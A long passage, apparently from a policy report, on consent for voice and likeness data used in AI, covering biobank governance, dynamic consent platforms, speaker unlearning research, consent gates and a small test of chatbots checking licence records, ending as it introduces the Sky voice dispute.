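Most people who join UK Biobank will never benefit personally. They take part because the research may help others, and what they agree to includes a promise that it will be in the public interest. A voice company usually can't promise this. Its models may do some public good, as they do for people who lose their speech, but the company will also sell the models for advertising and any other profitable use.

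UK Biobank also admits commercial researchers, although 31 participants withdrew after newspapers reported that insurance companies had used its data. The permitted purpose matters more than whether the applicant seeks profit. A committee can turn down applicants whose work isn't "health-related research in the public interest", whereas "improving our products" excludes almost nothing a company would want to do. Broad consent to voice training therefore makes sense only if the purpose is narrow enough to rule some uses out. For example, if donors gave recordings to build synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, a committee could easily tell that a casino advertisement fell outside that purpose.

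A committee could review developers who want to train on a collection of recordings much as UK Biobank reviews research projects. It couldn't review everything the model produces, because users of a popular voice service could generate more clips in a day than UK Biobank has approved projects in its history. With a fine-tuned replica, someone can still approve each customer or campaign, as performers do in ElevenLabs' marketplace. If anyone can download a base model, the committee can decide only whether to allow the training and whether to allow the release. It should probably be more cautious about both than a biobank is about another heart disease study.

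The committee would also need more independence. UK Biobank has little to gain from any particular study, but a voice company's own committee would be deciding whether its employer made money. Even UK Biobank relied mostly on people already connected to it for its inquiry. It told participants that three of its trustees and two external members of another of its committees carried out the inquiry with an independent security expert. They were fairly candid about the charity's failings, but a company that expected a lawsuit might not be. A separate trust that held the recordings would have less reason to protect the company.

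UK Biobank's approach to de-identification does not work well for digital replicas. Before UK Biobank releases data, it removes names, addresses and NHS numbers and gives each participant a code. It normally gives locations only to the nearest kilometre or so, and it blurs the faces in brain scans so that nobody can recognise the participant. A company making a digital replica could do without most of the other identifying details, but it needs the person's likeness.

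De-identification isn't perfect for health data either. The Next Web describes how a Guardian reporter found one volunteer's hospital records using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. The volunteer had cooperated, and UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without such help. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre nonetheless urged the charity to keep reviewing the risk as AI models improve. Health data still differs greatly from voice recordings, because a researcher would need a comparable sequence with a person's name attached to identify her from her genome, while someone who has met her may recognize her voice.

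Developers can de-identify speech with software that changes how a speaker sounds but keeps the words. This may be good enough for training a system to transcribe speech, but it is less suitable for a model that has to learn how real people sound. Donors to a base model may still be hard to find in the finished weights, if what researchers found about obscure people in image models also holds for voices.

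UK Biobank's experience is most useful on the question of control after release, because it has tried two approaches. For twelve years it gave researchers copies of the data and relied on contracts. It then began to keep the data and require researchers to work on it where it was held. A voice company has a similar choice between publishing a model's weights and running the model on its own servers. The 700 missing confirmations suggest that contracts work poorly once other people have the files.

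Checking files before release is harder when the file is a trained model. The Oversight Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A model's weights contain no rows of patients for a checker to spot, so they could easily pass as ordinary results. A fine-tuned voice model is a more extreme case, since it is useful only if it can reproduce the donor's voice. Releasing the model therefore releases her likeness, so whoever wants to control that likeness has to keep the model.

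The body that holds the recordings could let developers train a base model inside its own system, then release the model only if tests show that it doesn't reproduce any donor's voice. A model might pass these tests, and this procedure would protect donors fairly well. But the same model might clone a stranger's voice from a ten-second clip, and the tests wouldn't detect that risk. The stranger is in much the same position as the Havasupai who never gave blood. A committee could refuse to release the model to protect her, whatever the donors had signed, but only if its rules let it consider people outside the collection. UK Biobank's public-interest test is broad enough to allow that, and a committee overseeing voice recordings would need a similar one.

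## CHRIS and CTRL: consent that participants can change

UK Biobank's participants can leave whenever they like, but they can't stay and refuse one kind of study. Someone who is glad to help with heart research but doesn't want companies using her data has to accept both or withdraw. *Dynamic consent* would give her another option, because it lets people review, narrow, widen or withdraw their permission over time through a digital platform.

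The idea came from Ensuring Consent and Revocation, a research project that ran from 2008 to 2012 and worked with three biobanks in Oxford. The project aimed to let people turn consent on and off "as easily as turning on a tap", according to *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020).

### How the platform should work

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) proposes a website where a participant can log in to see how researchers have used her samples and data, what they found, and which new studies need volunteers. She can update her address, fill in surveys and choose how often the biobank contacts her. She also sets her permissions. She might allow a wide range of uses, as with broad consent, ask the biobank to approach her about each study, or set different rules for different types of research. The biobank decides which of these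 options to offer.

When a participant changes her choice, the people who use her data need to know. Kaye and colleagues proposed attaching a *sticky policy*, a statement of permissions that software can read, to each person's data. The biobank would encrypt the policy and data together, so anyone who received the data would also receive the terms. Kaye and colleagues also hoped to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting them, so that a researcher could get a result without seeing the participant's record.

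The systems built so far are more ordinary. *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform made for Australian Genomics, a national research programme. When a participant changes a choice on CTRL (pronounced "control"), the platform reports it to staff in a daily email and makes it available in a separate analysis tool. The most urgent information goes straight into the study's main database. The change takes effect because someone checks that database before sharing anything. Nothing in the data would stop a researcher who already had a copy from continuing to use it.

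### CHRIS

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. It follows the health of adults in Val Venosta, an alpine district in northern Italy with about 36,000 inhabitants. Italian privacy law required specific consent, and fresh consent for new studies, so the organisers decided that broad consent was not enough. Asking everyone again by conventional means would have cost too much.

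CHRIS sent letters to every eligible adult on the electoral lists, with up to two reminders, and 13,393 people joined by 2018. Recruitment moved from one municipality to the next over seven years, so the researchers had to use a model to find the response rate. Lundin, Melotti and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*, estimated it at 42.6%, which implies roughly 31,000 eligible people. Participants had a median age of 46, and 54% were women. They were somewhat better educated than their neighbours, and fewer of them reported having had cancer.

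Participants first gave consent on a screen at the study centre, with an assistant nearby. To take part, they had to agree to several conditions, such as letting CHRIS store their samples. But they could choose whether CHRIS might share their data, whether it could contact them again, which findings about their health they wanted to hear, and what should happen to their samples if they died or lost mental capacity. They could change these choices later online or by phone, and could leave the study by contacting the centre.

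*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.7% of participants allowed sharing with partner institutions and 98.6% allowed it through research databases. Participants differed more over what should happen if they died or became incapacitated, with 86% wanting their samples and data to stay available for research, 9% wanting them anonymised and 5% wanting them destroyed.

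Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people changed any of their choices. The most common change was about health findings, and a handful were about data sharing. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, though one came more than five years later. Mascalzoni and colleagues don't say how many people withdrew completely.

Far more people skipped their follow-up visit. Of the 3,832 who joined in the first three years, 21% refused or ignored the invitation. Many of them may still have been happy for researchers to use their stored blood. But it suggests that people who lose interest in a study usually stop taking part without logging in to change their settings, so their old permissions stay in force.

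CHRIS's consent model is also closer to broad consent than its name suggests. Participants agree to research in wide areas such as cardiovascular and neurological health, and a committee checks whether each project fits. If it doesn't, CHRIS contacts the participants and asks again, according to Eurac Research, the institute that runs the study. The platform's main contribution is to make asking again easy. When COVID-19 arrived, CHRIS quickly contacted more than 4,000 people and obtained their consent to a new survey entirely online.

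### CTRL

Australian Genomics tested CTRL on 600 patients whose genomes it was sequencing to find the cause of their heart conditions. The patients had already signed an ordinary consent form, and using CTRL was optional. This makes its uptake hard to compare with that of CHRIS, where everyone had to use the platform to join.

*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that recruiters offered CTRL to 226 patients or their parents at an appointment, and 66 declined outright. The team later emailed another 353 who had never been offered it, and tried again with those who hadn't responded. Of the 579 people invited, 91 (about 16%) registered, including 13 parents or guardians acting for a child. Those who registered were similar in age and education to those who didn't, although 39 of the 56 who signed up after the later emails were male.

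No registered participant had changed a choice by July 2022, when data collection ended. Two others registered but later withdrew from the heart study, so the team deleted their registrations.

A much larger group has since used an adapted version of CTRL. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people in Mackenzie's Mission, which tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. All of them could give detailed preferences about later research, but only 4,288 did, and the rest gave broad consent.

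| Percentage who said yes to | Heart patients (91 people) | Mackenzie's Mission (4,288 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 82 | 78 |
| Not-for-profit organisations | 80 | 78 |
| Government | 70 | 59 |
| Companies | 45 | 34 |
| Health and medical research | 82 | 82 |
| Population and ancestry research | 68 | 68 |

These people distinguished between uses that a single signature would have covered together. The last row covers the kind of research that offended the Havasupai, and a separate question about ancestry would have let those who donated blood easily refuse it.

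In Mackenzie's Mission, 282 people made 1,785 changes to their answers. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer and were probably just corrections to the form. Later changes tended to follow a prompt. Forty-two people changed their answers in the week after getting their test results, and 43 did so after the team warned them that the website would soon close.

Where the questions appeared seems to have mattered even more. On the main website, people had to open an optional page to find them, and 23% of users answered. Another 86 people, most of whom had run into technical trouble, used a version that showed the page during enrolment, and 87% of them answered. This second group was small and wasn't randomly chosen, but the gap is very large.

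### What the figures leave open

These studies are good evidence of how people use the platforms and what they say they prefer, but much weaker evidence of why people change nothing. Participants may be satisfied, or they may have forgotten the website exists. Teare and colleagues raise the same doubt about RUDY, a British study of rare diseases in which most participants also haven't updated their choices. They suggest that people may like the idea of control more than they like using it.

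Both explanations are probably true of some people, but the response to prompts in Mackenzie's Mission suggests that people often forget to change their choices or don't bother. If only 0.2% of a voice company's donors ever changed anything on its settings page, we would know little about whether the other 99.8% approved of how it had since used their recordings.

The figures are also little help in judging whether participants understood what they consented to. Heart patients who used CTRL did no better than the others on surveys of their knowledge, trust, regret and satisfaction, but too few people replied to tell whether CTRL helped. Most users apparently left the page with the three-minute introductory video before the video finished. Mackenzie's Mission didn't test whether people knew what sharing their genetic data involved.

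None of these studies measured whether dynamic consent protected anyone from harm. A participant who refuses commercial research can still have her records stolen. Her brother, who shares much of her DNA, has no consent settings unless he joins too, and a stranger whom a scammer fools with a cloned voice has none either.

### Burden, unequal use and missing data

In 2013 Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, who favour broad consent, argued that dynamic consent would pester participants about every new project, however trivial. Kaye and colleagues reply that a participant can choose broad consent on the platform and ask to be left alone. This answers the objection, but dynamic consent then still needs a committee to make decisions for participants who don't want to make them themselves.

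There is little evidence on whether people tire of these messages. Of the 91 heart patients, 58 asked for a message every time someone shared their data. By the time of the evaluation, 50 had received at least one, and five of those had received two. None of them logged in to stop the messages, but two are too few to show whether people would tire of them. A popular voice model might have thousands of customers, so its donors would have to set rules for types of use instead of judging each script.

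A consent website may also favour people who are comfortable with computers. Older participants in CHRIS found the platform harder to use, so the study offers paper, telephone and personal help. Haas and colleagues found no gap in age or education among the heart patients, but everyone in that comparison had already joined a genomics study, so the sample may have missed the people least likely to use such a website. The team also had no reliable information on ethnicity.

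Researchers also fear that their datasets will shrink or keep changing as people revise their choices. CHRIS suggests that this fear is exaggerated for academic health research, but companies have more reason to worry. CTRL treats "not sure" as a no, so more than half of the heart patients' data would be off limits to companies, as would about two-thirds of the data from people who answered in Mackenzie's Mission. A voice company might get more consent by paying its donors, or less because it couldn't promise them medical progress. The people who refused might also share an accent or a language, in which case the model would work badly for speakers like them.

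This is a real drawback, but it's odd to count it against dynamic consent. If two-thirds of people don't agree to a use when asked directly, a company that got the same data through one broad signature has only avoided finding out how many people wouldn't agree.

Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Medical research with human samples and health data*, would consider replacing the opt-in requirement with an opt-out rule. Researchers could then use data for certain purposes unless a person had refused, with strong safeguards and public engagement. That may be reasonable for publicly supervised medical research. But because so few people open an optional page, an opt-out rule would cover nearly everyone, including many who would have refused if asked. If a company trained voice models under such a rule, it would be hard to call the result consent.

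*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes a compromise that starts with broad consent. An app would regularly tell patients about finished and planned studies and let them withdraw from particular ones. This seems better than a single signature or endless requests, provided that the app sends patients these updates without their having to look for them.

The most serious objection is that the control may be only apparent. The organisation writes the questions, decides which answers rule a person out, and chooses how prominently to display the page. Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that the system is meant to let participants choose within limits set by strong governance. That's fair as long as the limits are clear, but it doesn't help with data that have already been shared. Haas and colleagues acknowledge in their account of CTRL's design that researchers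 can't retrieve shared data, so a participant who switches from yes to no usually controls only what happens next.

### Demonstrated consent

Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, propose to fix some of this with newer technology. A *blockchain* is a shared digital record that is very hard to alter after someone has added to it. Under their plan, which the *American Journal of Bioethics* printed in 2025 with a set of replies, it would work like this:

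1. A donor gives broad consent, with any exceptions she wants, and the biobank creates a unique digital token for her sample.
2. The token records the sample's location, the donor's permissions, and every planned and past use.
3. When a researcher requests the sample, a program checks the request against those permissions and grants or refuses access.
4. The donor can ask a chatbot what has happened to her sample. The chatbot looks up the study documents and explains them in language that suits her.
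5. She can change her permissions or withdraw, but she never has to log in.

Barnes and colleagues say the last point distinguishes their model from dynamic consent, which expects donors to keep managing their preferences. They had no working prototype. Barnes founded AminoChain, a company that sells blockchain products to biobanks, and two co-authors advise it.

Bartlett, Bowden, Devaney and Holm reply in *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* (2025) that, for a single biobank, the model is "essentially an extension of Dynamic Consent". This seems right, since Kaye and colleagues had already said that a participant could give broad consent, ignore the updates and return years later if she became curious. Bartlett and colleagues also note that if the chatbot explains the terms differently to each donor, it becomes harder to say exactly what each one agreed to.

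The case for using a blockchain is weak. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that donors would see the record only through the chatbot, and that a private company would probably run the blockchain. Donors then couldn't check the record for themselves, so an ordinary database would work as well. A permanent record is also hard to reconcile with the European right to have personal data erased. Barnes and colleagues hope that new encryption methods will solve this.

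A blockchain can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the entry was true or that no entries were left out. For example, when a postgraduate exported UK Biobank data through a colleague's account, even a tamper-proof ledger would have listed the colleague as the exporter.

The chatbot is the more promising part. Few people will read a study protocol, but many might ask "has a drug company used my blood?" if they could get a quick, accurate answer. Alexiou and colleagues worry that the chatbot would invent some answers, and they would make it optional. A biobank could add a chatbot to CHRIS or CTRL without using tokens.

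### What a changed choice depends on

Whatever the platform looks like, its switches work only if the organisation behind it can do three things.

A project that lets participants change their consent has to store each person's data separately, so that it can leave out one participant without affecting the rest. A biobank can usually do this because it stores labelled tubes and records.

A system that lets participants change their consent also has to be able to trace every use of their data, including copies held by other people. UK Biobank couldn't account for some old downloads, and a settings page would not have helped with those.

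Finally, it needs to prevent the next use when someone says no. Haas and colleagues think dynamic consent works best with databases that researchers can't download from. However, they doubt that current ones can handle so many individual rules, and they warn that a dataset that keeps changing may undermine a study's findings. One remedy is to freeze the dataset when each study begins and apply later refusals to the next study, as long as participants know about the delay.

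A company that keeps an actor's fine-tuned voice on its own servers could meet all three conditions. She could withdraw permission for advertisements, and the software could block an advertising script the same day. If a base model was trained on her voice, her refusal will affect only the next model the company trains, unless the company can also remove what the current model learned from her.

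## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Suppose a narrator lets a company train a base model on her recordings and changes her mind a year later. A platform like CHRIS's or CTRL's would let her withdraw her consent in about a minute. The company can then delete her files, retrain the model without them, alter the existing model so that it no longer copies her voice, or leave it unchanged and block requests for her voice.

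Which of these remedies is enough depends on what she objects to, because a remedy for one complaint can do almost nothing for another. She may dislike the company profiting from her recordings, or she may worry that someone will use the model to imitate her.

When someone withdraws consent, a company can easily delete their recordings, which keeps the files out of its next model and protects them from theft. But deletion doesn't change the current model's weights, which is largely why Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can meaningfully withdraw consent after training.

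### Retraining part of a model

The surest way to remove a donor's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without her data. This is very expensive for a large base model, especially if requests keep arriving. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019, presented at a security conference in 2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method called SISA that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into *shards* and trains a small model on each. The system answers a question by taking a vote of the small models' outputs. Each donor's data is in only one shard, so the developer can remove her influence by retraining just that shard's model. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in *slices* and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before her data was added.

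Suppose a company has 10,000 donors and divides them into 20 shards of 500, each with 50 slices of 10 people. The narrator is in slice 31 of her shard. The company loads the copy it saved after slice 30 and repeats the last 20 of the 50 stages. If every stage takes equally long, it redoes 20/50 × 1/20, or 2%, of the original training. It ends up with a system that it could have trained without her recordings.

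The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If 60 donors (0.6% of the total) withdraw at once and their data is spread randomly across the 20 shards, they will affect about 20 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) ≈ 19 shards, so the company has to retrain nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues also report that sharding saves time only when the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards.

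"Machine Unlearning" reports tests of SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 withdrawals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 withdrawals from a set of house-number photographs, with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points, but then SISA can't remove anyone's data from the starting model.

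These systems sort things into categories. Twenty small models can vote on whether a photograph shows a dog, but they can't sensibly vote on how to say a sentence. When *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applied SISA to generating data, it had to replace the vote with samples pooled from every small model. A voice company could perhaps send each request to one small model, but that model would have learned from only a twentieth of the speakers. Researchers are still developing SISA for sorting images, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

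### Teaching a model to ignore someone

Even perfect retraining would hardly protect the narrator from imitation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* with VoiceBox, a model that needs only a three-second clip to copy a voice it wasn't trained on. They trained it on about 50,000 hours of speech from roughly 7,000 people, then tried to remove ten randomly chosen speakers. They measured success with speaker-recognition software, which scored how closely the model's output matched the voice in the clip. On this scale, two real recordings of the same person score 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people score 0.09.

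After being retrained from scratch without the ten speakers' recordings, the model could still clone their voices almost as well as before. It had learned how to copy a voice from the other speakers' recordings, so it could copy these ten as it could any other voice missing from its training data.

Their own method, *teacher-guided unlearning*, trains the model to disregard clips of particular people:

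1. The developer keeps the original model as a "teacher" and makes a copy to alter.
2. The teacher reads a text without any clip to imitate, so it produces a random voice.
3. The copy gets the same text along with a clip of a removed speaker, and training pushes its output towards the teacher's random voice.
4. In about 80% of the training examples, the copy practises on other speakers as usual, so that it doesn't lose its general ability.

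| Similarity to the clip | Ten removed speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

Human listeners' ratings were consistent with the software's results. On a five-point scale, 25 people rated similarity to the removed speakers at 4.44 before the procedure and 1.28 after. The model performed almost as well as before for other people, even those whose voices resembled a removed speaker's, and the share of words it got wrong for them rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. But the procedure required considerable computation, taking 145,000 training steps compared with 500,000 for the original model.

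Unlearning also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, whose score fell from 0.678 to 0.186. So this kind of unlearning is a way to opt out of being imitated, and anyone could ask for it. It doesn't help a narrator who objects to the company using her work, because the altered model keeps whatever it learned from her about speech in general.

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) had less success with teacher-guided unlearning on F5-TTS, a different zero-shot model. After 430 hours of training, the removed speakers' score had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, while other speakers' had fallen from 0.678 to 0.549. They were proposing a rival method and may not have got the best results from this one, but their result is at least a reason not to generalise from VoiceBox.

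The number of people removed also matters. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) removed 1, 15 and then 100 speakers from a model called StyleTTS2. They measured how well similarity scores separated the removed speakers from everyone else, where 1 means perfectly and 0.5 means not at all. Their best results were 0.95 for one speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. The method that scored 0.95 also made speech much less clear when the model was given a clip of the removed speaker. A hundred removals isn't many for a popular service. UK Biobank received more than 100 requests within a month of the Xianyu listings becoming public.

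Face generators raise a similar problem. *PIU* (2026) removes people from Arc2Face, a model that generates portraits from a list of numbers describing a face, much as a zero-shot voice model uses an embedding. The method retrains a few layers so that the model generates a chosen substitute face instead. If the substitute is a real person, removing one person could produce more pictures of someone else, so a company would do better to choose an invented face.

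### Removed voices that return

Donors withdraw consent at different times, and removing one donor's voice from a model can undo an earlier removal. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, used teacher-guided unlearning to remove one speaker from VoiceBox, which lowered the score for how well the model copied her voice from 0.721 to 0.164. When they removed a second speaker the same way, the first speaker's score rose to 0.612. Nothing in the second round of training kept the model from copying her, and training on other people's voices largely restored its ability to do so.

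A company could prevent this by including her clips in every later round, but it would then have to keep the recordings of everyone who had asked it to delete them. Kim, Kang and colleagues call this the "data retention paradox".

Their solution, CORTIS, changes only the roughly 30% of weights that matter most for the new speaker relative to other people, including those already removed. It also cancels any part of a change that runs along directions the earlier removals used. After three requests, all three removed speakers scored below 0.18, and the method still worked after five. It did more harm to other speakers, whose score fell from 0.649 to 0.557 after the third request. Each removal took 3.5 hours instead of 29.

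CORTIS lets the company delete the recordings, but the company must still keep a mathematical record of which model weights mattered for each removed speaker. That record is far less sensitive than the speaker's voice, though a regulator might reasonably ask whether it is still the speaker's personal data.

Someone with a copy of the altered weights might also try to reverse the removal. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* tested this by training the model further on audio of the removed speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, their score rose to 0.735, but the model became bad at copying everyone else (0.303). With one minute per speaker, the attempt failed completely. The paper concludes that an attacker couldn't really recover the original model, and that anyone with 15 minutes of audio could get similar results from another model anyway.

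That's true but not very reassuring, because a fraudster who wants one person's voice won't care that the model has become worse at other voices. The test with one minute of audio may also have been too easy to pass, because the researchers trained the model only on the removed speakers. In the later experiment, training on other people unintentionally brought back the first speaker's voice without any recordings of her. An attacker could try to do this on purpose, and Kim, Kang and colleagues didn't test whether CORTIS would resist it.

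Even an irreversible removal would affect only one model. If the company had already published the original weights, anyone who kept them could go on cloning her.

### Checking whether a model knows a face

A donor who asks to be removed from a trained model needs a way to check that it happened. With a zero-shot voice model, she can supply a clip of herself and listen to the output. With an image model that generates people by name, she could type her name and look at the pictures, but an auditor checking thousands of people may not have photographs of them all for comparison.

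Alper and colleagues found in their NAMESAKES study that image models mostly reproduce famous faces. They also built a test that needs neither photographs nor access to the training data. It generates four pictures for a name and uses face-recognition software to check whether they show the same person. The faces tend to match if the model has memorised someone and differ if it is inventing a face. The test also compares the average face for each name with those for other names, since faces invented for different names often look alike.

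To measure how well this works, they paired each real name with a slightly altered one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Given a random real name and a random altered one, the test picked the real one 86% of the time on a model called SDXL-Base, and 95% of the time for the more famous half of the names. On the other three models, the figure was 77% to 79%. A perfect score isn't possible, because a model that never learned an obscure person's face will treat the real name like an invented one.

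This is good enough to estimate how many people a model has memorised, but not to settle a dispute about one person, and Alper and colleagues warn against using it that way. The test was also worse at predicting how closely pictures would resemble women and Black people, possibly because face-recognition software is less accurate for them. If the developer's unlearning procedure replaced a donor's face with one fixed substitute, all four pictures would match and the test would wrongly suggest that her face was still memorised.

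### Blocking a voice at the time of use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave the weights unchanged and restrict which requests it fulfills. The simplest way is to keep a list of people who have opted out. When a customer uploads a clip, software compares it with the list and blocks the request if it finds a match.

But the matching has to be accurate. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a filter that replaced a removed speaker's clip with someone else's. At the software's default threshold, it appears to have replaced other people's clips about as readily as the removed speaker's, which made the service nearly useless for cloning anyone. A filter given the speaker's identity worked well. A company could choose a better threshold, but it would still have to decide how many innocent customers to turn away to catch one impostor.

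Lee and colleagues propose TruS, a gentler approach that still generates speech but makes it sound less like the person who opted out, instead of refusing the request. When someone supplies a clip of that person, TruS measures how the model's internal activity differs from its average for 30 other speakers and subtracts much of the difference as the model generates speech. It needs no retraining and doesn't affect requests for other people's voices. But for people outside the training data, it reduced voice similarity only from 0.668 to 0.488. That would fail the standard set by Kim, Kang and colleagues, although the two studies may have measured similarity somewhat differently. Refusing the request is probably better for someone who is worried about fraud.

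To block someone's voice, a company needs to keep something to recognise it by. Keeping this seems an acceptable exception to deleting her data, provided she agrees and the company uses it for nothing else. Firms that send marketing emails similarly keep the addresses of people who have unsubscribed.

### Hugging Face's consent gate

An opt-out list protects only people who know about it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) reverses the default with a *voice consent gate*, which won't clone a voice until the speaker says aloud that she agrees. The demonstration version works like this:

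1. A language model writes two new sentences. One gives consent and names the voice model, and the other is about something ordinary, such as the weather, and adds a variety of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends taking the sound straight from a microphone so that nobody can upload an old recording.
3. Speech-recognition software checks that she said the right words.
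4. If she did, the gate opens, and the system uses that same recording as the clip to clone.

The last step is clever because the permission and the voice sample are the same recording. A scammer who has a clip from someone's podcast can't simply submit it, since the speaker never said today's sentence. This step also makes withdrawal easy if the company deletes the recording after each session, because the speaker can withdraw by not reading the next sentence. She doesn't have to find a settings page or remember that she signed up.

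Hugging Face admits that the gate is "not foolproof", because a scammer could generate the consent sentence with a different voice-cloning program. The software checks the words, not who is speaking. The gate also doesn't restrict what the voice says, so once it opens in the demonstration, the user can type anything. An actor who wanted to allow audiobooks but forbid political advertisements would need a second check on each script.

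Hugging Face suggests some changes that would weaken the link between permission and use. A developer could save the consent recording for later, or let the speaker approve the use of other recordings of herself. These options could help someone like Jennifer Wexton, the congresswoman whose synthetic voice came from her old speeches, who might not have been able to read a consent sentence clearly enough to pass the check. But saved consent needs an expiry date or a way to cancel it, and developers need to check that old recordings are of the person giving permission.

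### Ren's test of licence records

A larger service would probably store permissions in a database and have software check them before each use. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) describes five controls such a system would need, each with a test an outsider could run.

| Control | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system checks every use against the purpose, channel, period and form that the person allowed | It blocks a use outside those limits |
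| Provenance | People can trace a file to a recorded origin | Adding a record of origin doesn't change the decision about permission |
| Attribution | Information about AI origin and rights stays with the output | The output carries the required labels |
| Settlement | The company records each use and pays the agreed amount | Usage, price and payment match |
| Revocation | The person can narrow or withdraw permission | The system blocks requests made after withdrawal |

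Ren tested scope, provenance and revocation in 1,014 runs on the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi in November 2026. Each run included a picture of Ren, a licence record and a request from a fictional company's marketing team. The company wanted the picture for either a conference programme or a skincare advertisement.

In most runs, the prompt included a rule that any use of a real person's likeness needs that person's valid permission for that purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In the first experiment, none of the five systems allowed a request in 540 runs without valid permission. In some of those runs the licence covered a different purpose, and in others it had been valid until Ren withdrew it. The systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main part of that experiment, so they weren't just refusing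 everything.

Ren then left out the rule and asked the systems to write a caption and instructions for generating an advertising image. They complied in 12 of the 75 runs that lacked valid permission. Nine of these were by ChatGPT, which added a warning about the licence each time, though that wouldn't help much once the marketing team had the instructions and caption. No system complied in this part when the record showed that Ren had refused or withdrawn permission.

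Adding a record of where the picture came from led to errors. With the rule stated and no licence on file, the systems wrongly approved 0 of 29 requests when there was no record of origin and 5 of 30 when there was one. When the record also named the company as the copyright holder of the image file, they wrongly approved 8 of 30. All 13 errors involved a portrait that the record correctly described as AI-generated. The systems reasoned that nobody's permission was needed because an AI-generated picture doesn't show a real person, but this one was a recognisable portrait of Ren, made from a photograph of Ren.

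The errors occurred when there was no licence record. When Ren's refusal was on record, the systems approved 0 of 30 requests, even with a record of the picture's origin. A company that erases every trace of a licence after a withdrawal might therefore make wrongful use more likely. Keeping a short note of the person's refusal would be safer. Ren didn't test a withdrawn licence together with a record of origin, but the systems would probably treat it much like a refusal.

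The pilot has serious limits. All the pictures show the same person, only one picture was AI-generated, and each combination of conditions had three runs, so the error rates could be quite different for other people and pictures. Ren typed the licence and origin records into the prompt, so the systems never had to find a record, check that it was genuine or work out whose face it concerned, which are probably the harder parts of the job. The systems made decisions and wrote text but did not generate any images or speech. Ren also has a commercial interest in systems of this kind through a project with the cloud company Volcengine on licensed AI use of artists' likenesses, but says the project didn't determine the results.

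### Hosted models and public weights

Most of these measures work only if the company controls the computer that runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the opt-out list, the consent gate or the licence check. How much dynamic consent a voice company can offer therefore depends mainly on whether it has published the weights.

| What the donor wants | If the company hosts the model | If the weights are public |
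|---|---|---|
| See how people use her voice | The company can show her its logs | Nobody has a complete record |
| Rule out some uses | The company can check each script | She has to rely on licence terms and the courts |
| Allow more uses | Possible | Possible |
| End a fine-tuned replica | The company deletes it | The company can delete only its own copies |
| Stop zero-shot imitation | The company can refuse matching clips, with some mistakes | Unlearning can protect her only in new versions |
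| Take her recordings out of a base model | She has to wait for the next full retraining | Old versions stay in circulation |

Hosting makes these things possible, but the company still has to do them. It could fail to keep logs, or quietly stop checking scripts if a big customer complains. Donors would need a contract or a regulator to hold the company to its promises, and someone outside the company to run tests like Ren's.

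Permission to publish a model's weights is the one permission a donor can't usefully withdraw, so a company should ask for it separately and explain this in plain words. A donor might let a company train a model and keep it on its own servers, but refuse to let it publish the same model. Some donors will agree to publication because it lets researchers study the model and lets people run it privately at home. But a setting that offers to reverse the decision later would be misleading.

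For a hosted base model, the company could promise to leave a donor's recordings out of the next version and to retire the current one by a fixed date. Developers replace their models often, so this needn't cost much, and it would address the objection of a donor who doesn't want the company using her work. But the retraining experiment showed that the new version could still imitate her. Preventing that requires the block on matching clips, which the company should also offer to people who never donated recordings, since the model can copy them about as easily as donors.

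## Voices that sound like someone else: "Sky" and the Tsuda ruling

A company that blocks clips matching an opted-out voice will sometimes reject a customer who only sounds like the person on the list. Resemblance can also cause trouble for a developer that has treated its voice donor well, because an actor can validly license her own voice and listeners may still hear in it someone else who never consented.

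### Sky

OpenAI added five voices to ChatGPT in September 2023 and called one of them Sky. The dispute began on 13 May 2024, when the company used Sky to demonstrate a more expressive version of ChatGPT. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" that day.

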